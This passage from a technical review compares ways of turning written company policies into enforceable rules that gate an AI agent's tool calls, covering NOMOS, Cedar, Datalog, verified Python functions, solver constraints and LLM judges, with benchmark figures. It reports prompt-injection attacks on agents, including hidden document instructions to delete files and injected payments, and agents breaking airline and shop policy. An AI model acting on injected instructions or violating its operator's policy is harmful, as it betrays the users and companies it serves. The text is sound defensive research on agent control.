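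Like Hong and colleagues, Doshi and colleagues prefer agents with a fixed purpose. Such an agent has few tools, so an author can consider what could go wrong with each. All five test suites with verifiable rules for the whole agent have a fixed domain. Five is a small number, but the reasoning is sound and fits the calculation above. A general-purpose assistant might book a flight today and edit a spreadsheet tomorrow, so it may never do enough tasks of one kind to justify the work of writing rules for them.

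The restriction also leaves out coding agents such as Claude Code, which Hong and colleagues class as general-purpose because they can edit any file and run any command. An organization could still write rules for part of such an agent's work, such as publishing code, which involves the same few actions whatever the code does.

### Writing fewer rules

An author can also save time by finding rules that cover many cases. In *NOMOS*, three rules protect the customer of AgentDojo's simulated bank against nine possible attacker goals. The agent may send money only to recipients whom the customer has named or paid before. A new password has to come from the customer's own messages. The agent may not change anything unless the customer has asked for a change.

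Seven of the nine goals require a payment to an unknown recipient, so the recipient rule stops them however the attacker words the instructions. Without the gate, 46.5% of 288 attacks succeeded, and with it none did. In eight cases, however, the agent made an injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the rule allows. The developers of NOMOS also wrote the bank's policy, because AgentDojo has none, so a bank working from its own documents may need more than three rules to cover as many goals.

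Broad rules tend to block legitimate actions. In one banking task, the customer asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The gate blocks the payment because the customer has not named the recipient or paid it before. When no attack was present, the agent completed 70.8% of banking tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, though with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance. Elsewhere in AgentDojo, the completion rate fell by as much as 76 percentage points, mainly because users often want the agent to act on a name or address that it finds while reading. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests on the same suite, finer rules recovered more than half of the lost tasks, which suggests that writing only a few broad rules saves hours of work but can cause more tasks to fail.

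Hazard analysis is a way to choose which rules to write. Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which aviation engineers use to find accidents that can happen even when every component works. The analyst lists the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then identifies the losses they could suffer and the agent behaviour that could cause each loss. Finally, the analyst decides which losses are important enough to prevent and writes requirements only for those.

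Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and has tools for listing events, changing an event and sending e-mail. A user schedules treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its e-mail to colleagues. Each tool worked as intended, so an author who considered the tools separately could easily miss the danger. They find the danger by considering what people value. The user values privacy, among other things, and the other people in the meeting value prompt notice of changes.

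Doshi and colleagues turn these concerns into two rules. No e-mail may contain event details that are private to its recipient, and after every change to an event the agent must send one e-mail to each attendee. The simplest way to enforce the privacy rule is to block all e-mail once the agent has read the calendar, but the agent has to read the calendar to find the conflict, so it could never send the notice. They suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the e-mail, or allowing only approved templates, and either solution means more work for the specification's author.

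A test of the approach used Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for counterexamples up to a fixed size. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak when the model lacked the rules, but found none once they were added, and the agent in the model could still reschedule events and notify people. This is evidence that the rules are consistent with each other, but the test did not involve a running agent or measure how long the analysis took.

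Hazard analysis can also produce far too many candidates. Hong and colleagues ran an automated version with GPT-5 on the medical agent and got 5,138 possible requirements. At one minute each, a person would need about 86 hours to read them. The researchers drew 205 at random, had a model merge these into 77, and drew 20 of those at random. After splitting compound requirements and removing duplicates, they had 38. Drawing at random was a reasonable way to get an unbiased sample for research, but a hospital would have to rank the losses by severity, which requires the judgement that the automated version left out.

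### Who else could do the work

Some proposals assign the work to the user. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which turns a user's request into a small program and tracks where each value in it comes from. Before a tool runs, CaMeL checks the values against security policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and update these policies, and that this is a burden.

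The burden depends on the user. An airline can assign an engineer to write the policies and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Someone who wants an assistant to sort private e-mail would have to write policies for a single mailbox, probably without knowing the notation, much like the agent with 10 tasks a month.

Doshi and colleagues would have tool suppliers do part of the work. Many suppliers already describe their tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Their proposal would extend MCP to require each supplier to label what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output can be trusted. A calendar tool would then mark an event as private, and every company using the tool could write rules about private data without labelling its own events.

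This would save a lot of repeated work, since one supplier can serve thousands of customers. But the gate would then rely on labels from outsiders. A careless supplier could mark private data as public, and a malicious one could mark its own output as trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only trusted suppliers or require someone to certify the labels, though certification also takes work. A supplier also can't know everything that matters to its customers. An event titled "Lunch with Anna" may be harmless at one company but reveal a secret merger at another.

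Several parts of this work are still topics for future research. Doshi et al. plan to study how developers can write and maintain labels efficiently, and He et al. hope that better automatic formalization will reduce their manual checking. The developers of NOMOS have automated more of the checking, but they still prepare a list of predicates by hand before a model can translate a policy.

### Leaving the rules in plain language

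A company could avoid formalization by having a second language model judge each call against the policy as written. Google offers this to business customers as a preview called "semantic governance policies". According to Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, legal or compliance staff write rules in ordinary language, and a model compares each proposed call with those rules and with the user's request. If the call fails either comparison, the system replaces it with a denial message. The comparison with the user's request works even if nobody has written any rules.

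In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search files, send e-mail and delete drafts. The team's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses inside the company until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an e-mail to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user didn't ask for it.

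The finance rule takes one sentence in plain language, but a formal version would be harder to write than it looks. A program can easily check the date and the recipient's address, but not whether an e-mail contains unreleased results. The author would have to either label every file and track its contents through the model, or block all outside e-mail until the announcement.

Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Help Net Security, warns customers that "because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." She recommends reviewing verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them, and using the judge alongside other controls. Customers also have to put any fact that a rule depends on, such as the announcement date, into the agent's instructions. Some of the authoring work therefore remains in a different form, because somebody has to read verdicts and keep those facts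 current.

Customers also have to do technical set-up. They use their own network to run the component that applies the rules, according to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, and Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* begins with six cloud services that they have to enable. A formal gate needs similar preparation, so plain language saves work only in writing and checking the rules.

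The judge also makes conversations slower. NOMOS compares its own gate with a rebuilt version of PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the whole conversation before each call that changes data. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, an average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the judge, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the gate. With neither, it took 20.1 seconds. The judge needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate needed none and decided in microseconds. Because a competitor rebuilt PolicyGuard for this test, the exact percentage may not apply to the original, but any judge of this kind has to call a model for each decision.

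Every customer waits the extra 16 seconds, whereas the engineer's time per task, 5 seconds in the earlier illustration, shrinks as volume grows. The agent completed about as many tasks with the judge (47.2%) as with the gate (47.6%). With a smaller judge that a company could run on its own machines, the agent solved 16% of tasks in all five attempts, half as many as with the gate.

He and colleagues tested a judge by setting up NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails so that the agent's own model checked each call against the full airline policy. With GPT-5.4-mini, violations fell from about 31 per run to 21. AgentSpec, with the translated rules, reduced them to about four. The comparison favours AgentSpec, because they counted violations of the same rules they had given it, while the judge was given only the policy document. Still, 21 violations in 50 tasks is a lot for an airline to accept. A more capable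 judge would probably do better.

NOMOS also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 calls that changed data, to test the hand-written rules used to measure violations. The model and the rules disagreed 77 times on the clauses that the rules covered. In 30 of these cases, the recorded data showed that the model was wrong. It said that 23-hour-old bookings were too old for the 24-hour cancellation period, and it objected that nobody had checked for flown segments on reservations whose flights were all in the future. Most of the other disagreements were about interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from a customer covers several announced changes.

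In three cases the model was right and the rules were wrong, including a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. When the model was given the whole policy, it also flagged 14 calls under clauses that nobody had written a rule for, including a cancellation for a reason the customer's insurance didn't cover.

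## Translating a written policy into formal rules

He and colleagues had a language model draft their specification and then compared the draft with the policy clause by clause. A translation pipeline does this work in fixed steps. Software splits the policy document into clauses, a model maps the words of each clause to tools and predicates and proposes rules, and another program checks the proposed rules. The pipeline outputs the rules that pass, each with the sentence it came from. Existing designs differ mostly in how much the model may write and in what checks its output.

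### One sentence through the pipeline

Only one of NOMOS's four passes calls a model. Its developers published every rule it compiled and counted the candidates at each step, so readers can trace a single policy sentence through all four passes, such as "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" from the airline policy in τ²-bench.

The parsing pass is ordinary code. It cuts the document into clauses and records the section each clause came from.

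In the extraction pass, a model reads a clause and completes the phrase "block when …". It must choose the condition from a closed list and name the tools to block. For the basic-economy sentence, the proposed rule blocks "update_reservation_flights" when the reservation's cabin is basic economy.

Software, not the model, then decides whether the rule is a prohibition (a "forbidden" rule) or a precondition. The basic-economy condition becomes a prohibition, while the requirement for the user's confirmation becomes a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some were backwards, blocking the case the policy allowed. The developers report that the closed list eliminated these errors, although one of their telecom rules still blocked payment requests exactly when the policy permitted them.

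The closed list also handles sentences that give permission. A gate needs a rule for when to refuse, so the policy on cancelling unflown tickets becomes "block the cancellation when none of the four grounds applies". The list contains a single condition for this, "cancellation_ineligible". A programmer has already written the code that tests the four grounds, so the model only has to match the sentence to that condition.

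The model's proposals vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness. NOMOS therefore runs the extraction five times and later keeps only the proposals that appear in a majority of runs. It counts each combination of rule type, predicate and tool separately, so a rule can be kept for one tool and dropped for another.

Before the vote, the resolving pass checks each candidate against the tool schemas and two small tables written by hand. One table lists the tools that can change a predicate from "blocked" to "allowed", such as the lookup that authenticates a customer. The other lists the arguments that each predicate reads. For the basic-economy candidate, the checks go as follows:

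- The condition is on the closed list.
- The airline has a tool called "update_reservation_flights".
- The predicate reads a reservation number, and the tool takes one as an argument.
- No tool can clear the condition, so the rule can't be blocking its own remedy.
- No other rule requires the opposite status for the same tool.

All of these checks compare names, so the pass takes milliseconds and needs neither a solver nor a model. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the shop candidates because of structural defects. But the pass doesn't process the policy sentence itself, so it can't determine whether "cabin_is_basic_economy" is the right condition for that sentence.

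The last pass writes out the surviving rules. The one for basic economy contains this information:

```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       forbidden
predicate:  cabin_is_basic_economy
tools:      update_reservation_flights
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

The clause lets an auditor check the rule against the policy's wording, and a blocked agent receives the rule's name and clause in the error message. An auditor who knew the tools would notice that this rule blocks a change the policy allows. Basic-economy customers may change cabin if they keep their flights, but the same tool makes both kinds of change, and the rule blocks both.

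For the airline, five extraction runs produced 79 candidate rules, which were reduced to 10. For the shop, 53 candidates were reduced to 5. Most of the reduction is harmless because 42 of the airline candidates and 45 of the shop candidates were duplicates, which is expected when the same extraction is run five times.

The compiler doesn't turn every part of a policy into rules. It found candidate rules in six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the shop policy. It can also drop part of a sentence. Under the clause about flown segments, the agent can't help and must transfer the customer, but only the ban on cancelling became a rule. The compiler also turned advice on how to work into a rule. The shop policy tells the agent to collect all the items a customer wants changed into a list before calling the tool, and the compiler turned this into a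 check on the number of items.

### What the compiled rules achieved

The developers tested the rules on 50 airline tasks, five times each, and 114 shop tasks, four times each. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model that a company can run on its own machines, both compiled the rules and acted as the agent. The developers counted violations using hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, that were separate from those the gate enforced.

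| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The size of the drop depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" from the customer for every change. If one "yes" may cover several changes the agent announced together, the ungated rates fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, and the gated rates are 2.6% and 5.3%. The reduction is still large for the airline, but for the shop it shrinks from a factor of 4.5 to 2.6, and the shop's gain in tasks completed without a violation nearly disappears.

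Missing confirmation was also the main reason the gate blocked calls, accounting for 61% of the 226 blocked calls in the airline tests and 84% of the 208 in the shop tests. A large part of the improvement therefore came from requiring confirmation, a rule that any engineer would have thought of.

In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler produced no rule. One restricts where a refund may go, and the other bans exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written rules had originally missed both clauses too. Before the developers added them, the measured violation rate for the same gated runs was 3.3%, less than half the final figure.

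Another measure of coverage is how many of the ungated agent's violations the compiled rules would have stopped. They would have refused 228 of the 234 airline calls that the hand-written rules refuse, but only 153 of the 190 shop calls. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had a model generate AgentSpec rules for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. According to *NOMOS*, those rules had a precision of about 96% and a recall of 71%, so nearly everything they flagged was a real risk, but they missed almost three in ten risks.

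The airline gain of 8.4 percentage points in task completion and the small loss in the shop could both be due to chance. For the airline, however, the share of tasks that the agent solved in every one of several attempts rose by more, and some of those gains were statistically significant.

The airline result looks stronger with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B. With the same ten rules, violations fell from 86.9% of data-changing calls to 7.1%, and completed tasks rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the gated agent executed only 28 data-changing calls in 250 conversations. It completed 117 conversations successfully, so it changed no data in at least 89 of them. Many airline tasks evidently test whether the agent declines a request that the policy forbids. A strict gate helps with those tasks, which makes the improvement easier to explain, but they are weak evidence of whether the gate allows the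 changes that customers are entitled to.

The developers also compared the compiled airline rules with two alternatives, using the same gate and agent. One was the hand-written set of 16 rules. The other came from the same pipeline but used a leading commercial model for extraction, and had 14 rules after the gate dropped one on loading. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the locally compiled rules, 42.8% with the hand-written ones and 46.4% with the commercial model's. Only the difference between the local and hand-written rules was statistically significant, and the developers sensibly don't make much of it. With 50 tasks, the comparison could easily miss a difference of a few points in either direction.

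The developers have published the rules and the hand-written checker, so outsiders can check both. Outsiders can't repeat the translation, because the developers have not published the extraction prompt, the two tables or the code behind the predicates.

### Letting the model write more

In NOMOS, the model picks from a list. Other designs let the model write policies or program code. These can express more but allow more errors, so such designs need other kinds of checks.

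#### Cedar policies

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) have a model write policies in Cedar, the language of Amazon's gate. Software first converts the tool definitions into a Cedar schema, which lists the actions and data fields that a policy may use. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the policies from the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the policy document.

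Two critics examine the draft. The deterministic one uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, fields that aren't in the schema, rules that have no effect, and rules that contradict each other. It sends errors back to the model for up to three more attempts. The other critic is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compares the policies with the original text using a scoring guide. A second call to the same model reviews the first one's judgement. The deterministic critic is reliable, but like the checks in NOMOS, it can't detect a well-formed rule that doesn't match the original text. The model-based critic might detect such a rule, but it can also be wrong.

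Mondl and colleagues applied the pipeline to Hong and colleagues' medical policy and replayed recorded runs of the medical agent through the resulting Cedar policies. In some runs, Hong and colleagues' hand-written gate had been active and had prevented every violation of the 23 requirements it covered. Among those runs, the Cedar policies still blocked at least one action in 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs with manipulative requests. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their policies cover substantially more of the policy document than the gate does.

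They probably do, but a block rate is weak evidence for it. Of the same ordinary runs, 86 included an attempt to change a medical record, and the policies blocked 85 of them. Of the runs with manipulative requests, 32 included such an attempt, and the policies blocked all of them. Two rules, one requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity before a change and one requiring confirmation, fired 416 times each, which suggests that they stopped almost every change the agent tried to make. The recorded agents may have skipped both steps every time, but a policy that banned all changes would have scored at least as well.

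The replay also shows that much of a working specification comes from outside the policy document. Mondl and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, copy constraints from the code that Hong and colleagues had written for the medical tools, because nobody could have derived them from the policy text. These constraints include the time window for a record's date and the coding system for a drug. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired at least once, 15 came from the policy and 14 from the code.

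#### Datalog rules

Palumbo and colleagues use an ordinary language model to translate natural language into Datalog. They acknowledge that the translation has no formal guarantee, because the model may omit a clause, add a rule that the policy doesn't support, or get a condition wrong. To catch omissions and unsupported rules, they check that every relevant requirement has at least one rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. Software can also search the Datalog for contradictions and for rules that a more general rule makes redundant. A check may fail because a sentence in the policy document is ambiguous and so has no single correct translation.

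Datalog lets a translated rule stay close to its sentence. The ban on sending sensitive data outside the company after reading untrusted input, for example, needs one predicate for each condition:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

A reviewer can check this rule against the sentence in a few seconds. Checking the rules that define "Tainted" and "HasSecret" takes longer, and those definitions contain most of the meaning.

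Palumbo and colleagues tested three models as the agent with both τ²-bench policies translated into Datalog, making four attempts at each task. Average task success rose from 74.7% without a gate to 81.5% with one for the airline, and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the three without a gate, lost 1.5.

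The gains came from tasks where the gate blocked at least one call. This happened in 33 of the 150 combinations of a model and an airline task, and success in those 33 rose by 31.1 points. This is good evidence that the agents recovered from being blocked and that the rules were roughly right. It doesn't measure how accurate the translation was, because if the rules left out a policy requirement that the test suite doesn't score, these figures would be the same.

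*NOMOS* notes that success rose more in an earlier version of the same work, from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks from the two domains. The newer trials cover all 164 tasks, so they give a better idea of what a company could expect.

#### Guard code with tests

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM (2025) have a model write code for each tool. The code runs before the tool and allows or blocks the call. According to *NOMOS*, a model also invents examples of calls that comply with the policy and calls that violate it, and software turns these into tests. If the code fails a test, the model rewrites it.

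For the basic-economy sentence, a good set of examples would include an economy ticket with new flights, a basic-economy ticket with new flights, and a basic-economy ticket with the same flights in a better cabin. A test built from the last example would have caught the mistake in the NOMOS rule. But the model has to generate that example first, and if it misinterprets the policy when it writes the code, it may well make the same mistake when it writes the tests.

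Zwerdling and colleagues guarded against this by scoring the finished code with 61 further tests that people had written. They used the airline domain of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Companies could do the same. Someone who knows the policy would probably find it easier to write 61 examples than to write rules in a formal notation.

#### Code with a proof

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a policy as a Python function, together with a contract for that function. A separate program then tries to prove that the function fulfils the contract for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

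Like a tool contract, this one has a precondition P and a postcondition Q. For a function f, one writes it as

{P} f {Q}

For cancellations, the function f might take the booking's age and whether any segment has been flown, and return "allow" or "deny". The precondition P could state that the age isn't negative, and the postcondition Q that f returns "deny" whenever a segment has been flown. If f allowed any booking made in the last 24 hours without checking for flown segments, the verifier would fail to prove Q and report the error.

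The translation takes several rounds:

1. A model drafts the function, the contract and a list of the arguments that the function needs.
2. A model looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
3. A model writes tests, and the function goes back for revision until it passes them or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.
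4. Nagini, a verification program for Python, tries to prove that the function fulfils its contract. Failures again go back to the model.

The proof shows that the function satisfies the contract, but not that the contract matches the policy document. Since a model writes both the function and the contract, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check the contract by hand. The gate also relies on a language model when it runs. The model reads the agent's data to fill in the function's arguments, and it can misread that data.

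Agent Security Bench attacks agents through their instructions, memory and tool results. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the model behind the agent. The verified policies reduced this to zero for all four models, but so did simply asking a language model whether each action complied. The agent completed more of its own tasks under the verified policies than under this simple judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it completed 63.3% of tasks under the verified policies and 40.2% under the judge.

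Much of that advantage may come from how the gate responds after blocking a tool call. Miculicich and colleagues tested several responses with the same model. When the gate blocked the call and returned nothing, the agent completed 44.6% of tasks, not far above the judge's figure. When the gate also returned the violated policy and a request for a new plan, completion rose to 63.3%. The proof seems to have added little measurable benefit on the benchmark. Drafting the policy reduced average attack success from 53.5% to about 10%, and by their account the remaining attacks were already failing before the proof stage.

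Two access-control benchmarks are closer to translating a policy. In EICU-AC, an agent answers questions about intensive-care databases and must refuse questions outside the user's role. The generated policies produced the right decision every time. In Mind2Web-SC, rules bar certain users from certain web activities. Accuracy there was 95% to 97%, and the policies caught at least 99% of forbidden actions, but between 5% and 9% of their refusals were mistaken. The rules in both benchmarks are short and explicit, so an airline's policy would be a harder test.

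#### Constraints for a solver

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, translate policies into constraints for an SMT solver. According to *NOMOS*, a model helps with the translation but a person guides it, and the solver checks every call while the agent runs. In the solver's input language, the basic-economy rule could be:

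```
(assert (=> (= cabin "basic_economy") (not flights_changed)))
```

The arrow means "implies", so if the cabin is basic economy, the call must not change the flights. This version allows a cabin upgrade. The improvement comes from "flights_changed", a predicate that compares the new flights with the old ones. Someone has to define this predicate, and a person who knows the tool would probably notice that it is needed, which is a reason to involve people during the translation as well as at the end.

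### Commercial versions

Amazon sells a translator as part of the gate described earlier. Customers of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, can describe a rule in ordinary words and have the service produce the Cedar policy. This natural-language authoring has been generally available since March 2026.

A translator can't express more than its target language allows. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so no wording of "check the flown status before cancelling" will produce a Cedar policy that searches the history for the check. A good translator would have to alert the policy's author to this. The worst outcome would be a valid policy that covers only the part of the sentence Cedar can handle. Mondl and colleagues face the same limit and list both ordering rules and access to the agent's history as future work.

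In the post *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS extends its natural-language authoring to rules about behavior over time, using a language called Dogwood. These rules are harder to translate because the author has to decide how long a check remains valid and whether a failed attempt counts, and policy documents rarely specify either.

### The vocabulary that people still write

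The checks in NOMOS take little compute because they use a closed list of predicates, which people have to write. The list for the three τ²-bench domains has 34 predicates. Each needs code that checks whether its condition is true, an entry listing the tools that can clear it, and an entry listing the arguments it reads.

Much of the formalization happens before the model sees the policy, as a comparison of the list with the compiled rules shows. Each of the ten airline rules and five shop rules attaches one predicate to one or more tools, and within each set no two rules share a predicate. For example, the airline predicate "payment_limits_violated" corresponds to a sentence that limits a booking to one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. A compiled rule has no field for a number, so a programmer must have read the policy and written these limits into the predicate's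 code.

The model therefore matches sentences with conditions and conditions with tools, which is useful because it attaches a source to every rule. This limited role also makes it less surprising that the compiled rules did as well as the hand-written ones. For basic economy, the compiled and hand-written rules use the same predicate and make the same mistake about cabin changes. The comparison shows that a small model can assemble rules from parts that people have prepared, but not whether it could have formalized the airline's policy without those parts.

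The developers don't report how long the vocabulary took to write. If each of its 34 predicates took about ten minutes, as each of He and colleagues' airline rules did, the total would be just under six hours. That is probably too low, because a predicate requires working code, while a rule only has to mention the predicate. But some predicates can be reused. "The user has confirmed" applies to both the airline and the shop, and a second airline could presumably use most of the first one's list.

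The compiler can't express a rule that needs a condition missing from its list. The developers found this when they moved from AgentDojo's bank suite to its suite for Slack, a workplace messaging service. None of the four conditions on the bank list could detect that a message contained a link the user had never mentioned, and with rules compiled from that list, 18.1% of attacks succeeded. The developers then added two conditions, one for links and one for any target the user hadn't named. Even so, 14.3% of attacks still succeeded, because the compiler kept applying an old condition to tools that lack the argument that condition reads. An extra check then replaced the old condition with one of the new ones. After that, no attack succeeded, but the gate now also blocked most of the legitimate tasks.

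The developers had designed the two new conditions with these suites in mind. A company would have to write such conditions for its own tools before it knew which attacks or mistakes to expect.

Other designs need less preparation of this kind, but people have to do other work instead, as the last column of the table shows.

| Design | What the model writes | What checks it before use | What people still do |
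|---|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | A choice of listed condition and tools for each clause | Comparisons of names, then a vote | Write the predicates and two tables |
| Mondl and colleagues | Cedar policies | Cedar's own tools and a model | Supply requirements that the policy text leaves out |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Datalog rules | Checks for missing and invented rules, and for contradictions | Define the facts and labels, and revise rules that fail |
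| Zwerdling and colleagues | Guard code for each tool | Tests from generated examples | Write further tests to score the code |
| Miculicich and colleagues | A Python function and its contract | Generated tests and a proof | Resolve ambiguities and check the contract |
| Winston and colleagues | Solver constraints, with help | A person during translation | Guide the translation |

Miculicich and colleagues come closest to doing without a prepared vocabulary, since the model determines which arguments its function needs, but every check then requires a model call to fill those arguments in. A programmer can write the predicate "no segment flown" once and test it. If a model instead answers the same question anew for every cancellation, nobody has to write the predicate, but the model could get the answer wrong each time.

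## Faults in translated rules

A gate enforces a badly translated rule exactly as written. Some faulty rules cannot work under any policy, so software can find them without checking the policy text. Other rules run but block calls the agent is supposed to make, and some requirements never become rules.

### Rules that cannot work

*NOMOS* gives the most detailed count of such faults. Its compiler found structural faults in 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the τ²-bench airline and in 7 of the 53 for the shop.

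| Fault | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for read-only calls | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" without good reason | 11 | 2 |
| The rule names a tool that doesn't exist | 0 | 0 |

The model read each policy five times, so the same mistake can appear in the table more than once. The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because people expect a language model to invent things. The tools were all real, but the model attached the wrong conditions to them.

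The first fault came from the shop's login requirement. The policy requires the agent to start by authenticating the customer, which it does by looking up their record from an e-mail address or from a name and zip code. The model translated this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool.

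In the airline rules, the model attached the confirmation requirement to eight tools that only read data or calculate, so a customer would have had to approve a flight-status check.

The third fault occurs when the model attaches a condition to a tool that doesn't supply the necessary data. In five airline candidates, the model attached an insurance condition to the flight-change tool, which lacks the argument the condition uses. In the τ²-bench version of the gate, such a rule blocks the tool permanently.

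A condition can also make sense in one domain but be impossible to meet in another. The τ²-bench domains share a list of predicates, and the model required authentication in the airline domain. That domain has no authentication tool, so the agent could not meet the requirement.

The compiler rejected the "all tools" rules when it had no basis for narrowing them. One rejected rule, about who may receive compensation, would otherwise have controlled whether a customer could book a flight.

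### Comparing sets of names

NOMOS finds these faults by comparing names. Suppose a rule has the predicate p and guards a set of tools T. Let S be all the tools in the domain, W the tools that change data, and Args(t) the argument names of tool t. The two hand-written tables supply the rest: Enable(p) is the set of tools that can clear the predicate, and Reads(p) is the set of arguments it reads. The main checks are:

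```
Impossible condition:  reject the rule if Enable(p) ≠ ∅
                       and Enable(p) ∩ S = ∅
Read-only calls:       if p is a confirmation, T becomes T ∩ W
Missing argument:      remove t from T if Reads(p) ≠ ∅
                       and Reads(p) ∩ Args(t) = ∅
Own remedy:            T becomes T \ Enable(p)
```

∅ is the empty set, ∩ keeps only the elements two sets share, and \ removes the second set's elements from the first. If no tools remain in T, the compiler rejects the rule.

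For the login rule, T starts as all the shop's tools, and Enable(p) contains the two lookup tools. The last check removes those two from T, so the repaired rule applies to the remaining ten. It still requires authentication before the agent reads or changes an order, but the customer can now authenticate.

The developers also drew a new set of candidates, 69 for the airline and 46 for the shop, and compiled it several times with different checks turned off. With every check on, the compiler produced eight airline rules and four shop rules, all of which could work. With no checks, it produced 14 airline rules, of which eight could never work properly, and five shop rules, of which three couldn't. The perfect result with the checks on means little, because the developers defined a broken rule by nearly the same conditions that the checks test for. The result without checks is more informative,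 because it shows that more than half of the rules in both domains were broken.

Voting doesn't replace the checks. When the developers turned off only the check for a rule's own remedy, the login rule still passed the majority vote. Voting removes errors that the model makes occasionally, but the model made this one repeatedly.

A stronger model doesn't remove the need for these checks either. The leading commercial model proposed 91 candidate rules for the airline domain, and six had conditions that read a missing argument. It also produced an authentication rule that covered all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. The gate dropped that rule because it repeats most of the checks when it loads the file.

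NOMOS checks each rule for deadlocks separately, so it misses deadlocks between two rules. Suppose one shop rule blocks order lookups until the customer is authenticated, and another blocks authentication until the agent has looked up an order. Neither rule blocks the action that would satisfy it, so both pass the check, but together they block both tools forever. The developers built a two-rule file with this kind of deadlock from their own predicates, and NOMOS loaded it without flagging the deadlock.

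The same tables contain enough information to find many such deadlocks:

1. Start with the tools that no rule blocks, and those whose conditions don't depend on another tool.
2. Add each tool whose remaining conditions the agent can clear with tools already in the set.
3. Repeat until the set stops growing.

The agent can never call a tool that is still outside the set. This search would take as little compute as the existing checks and would be a sensible addition to them.

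### A reversed rule

A rule can pass every structural check and still block exactly the calls that the policy allows. The telecom policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". NOMOS compiled this sentence into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed the structural checks because the predicate and the tool both existed and the arguments matched.

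Replay exposed the fault. The developers ran the compiled rules over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. They considered only conversations that the test suite had scored as successful, and for each combination of a rule and a tool they calculated

refusal rate = calls the rule would have refused / all calls to that tool

The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had also attached the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The policy forbids restoring a line while a bill is overdue, so deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection. NOMOS therefore flags a combination of rule and tool, which lets a developer detach the condition from one tool and keep it on the other.

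The rule would have done a lot of damage if it had gone live, because 49 of the 96 successful telecom conversations included a payment request. The replay used no model calls, and it produces the same result every time because the gate is deterministic.

This is a good demonstration, but it is a single case. NOMOS flags a combination when the refusal rate reaches 90%. The developers chose 90% instead of 100% because the rule they already knew to be wrong had refused 47 of 49 calls. They had no second reversed rule to test the threshold on.

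The airline and shop results show how hard it is to choose a threshold. No combination there reached 90%, but the airline's confirmation rule, which is correct, would have refused five of six bookings. If it had refused the sixth too, the replay would have flagged it. The replay did not flag the basic-economy rule, which wrongly blocks cabin upgrades.

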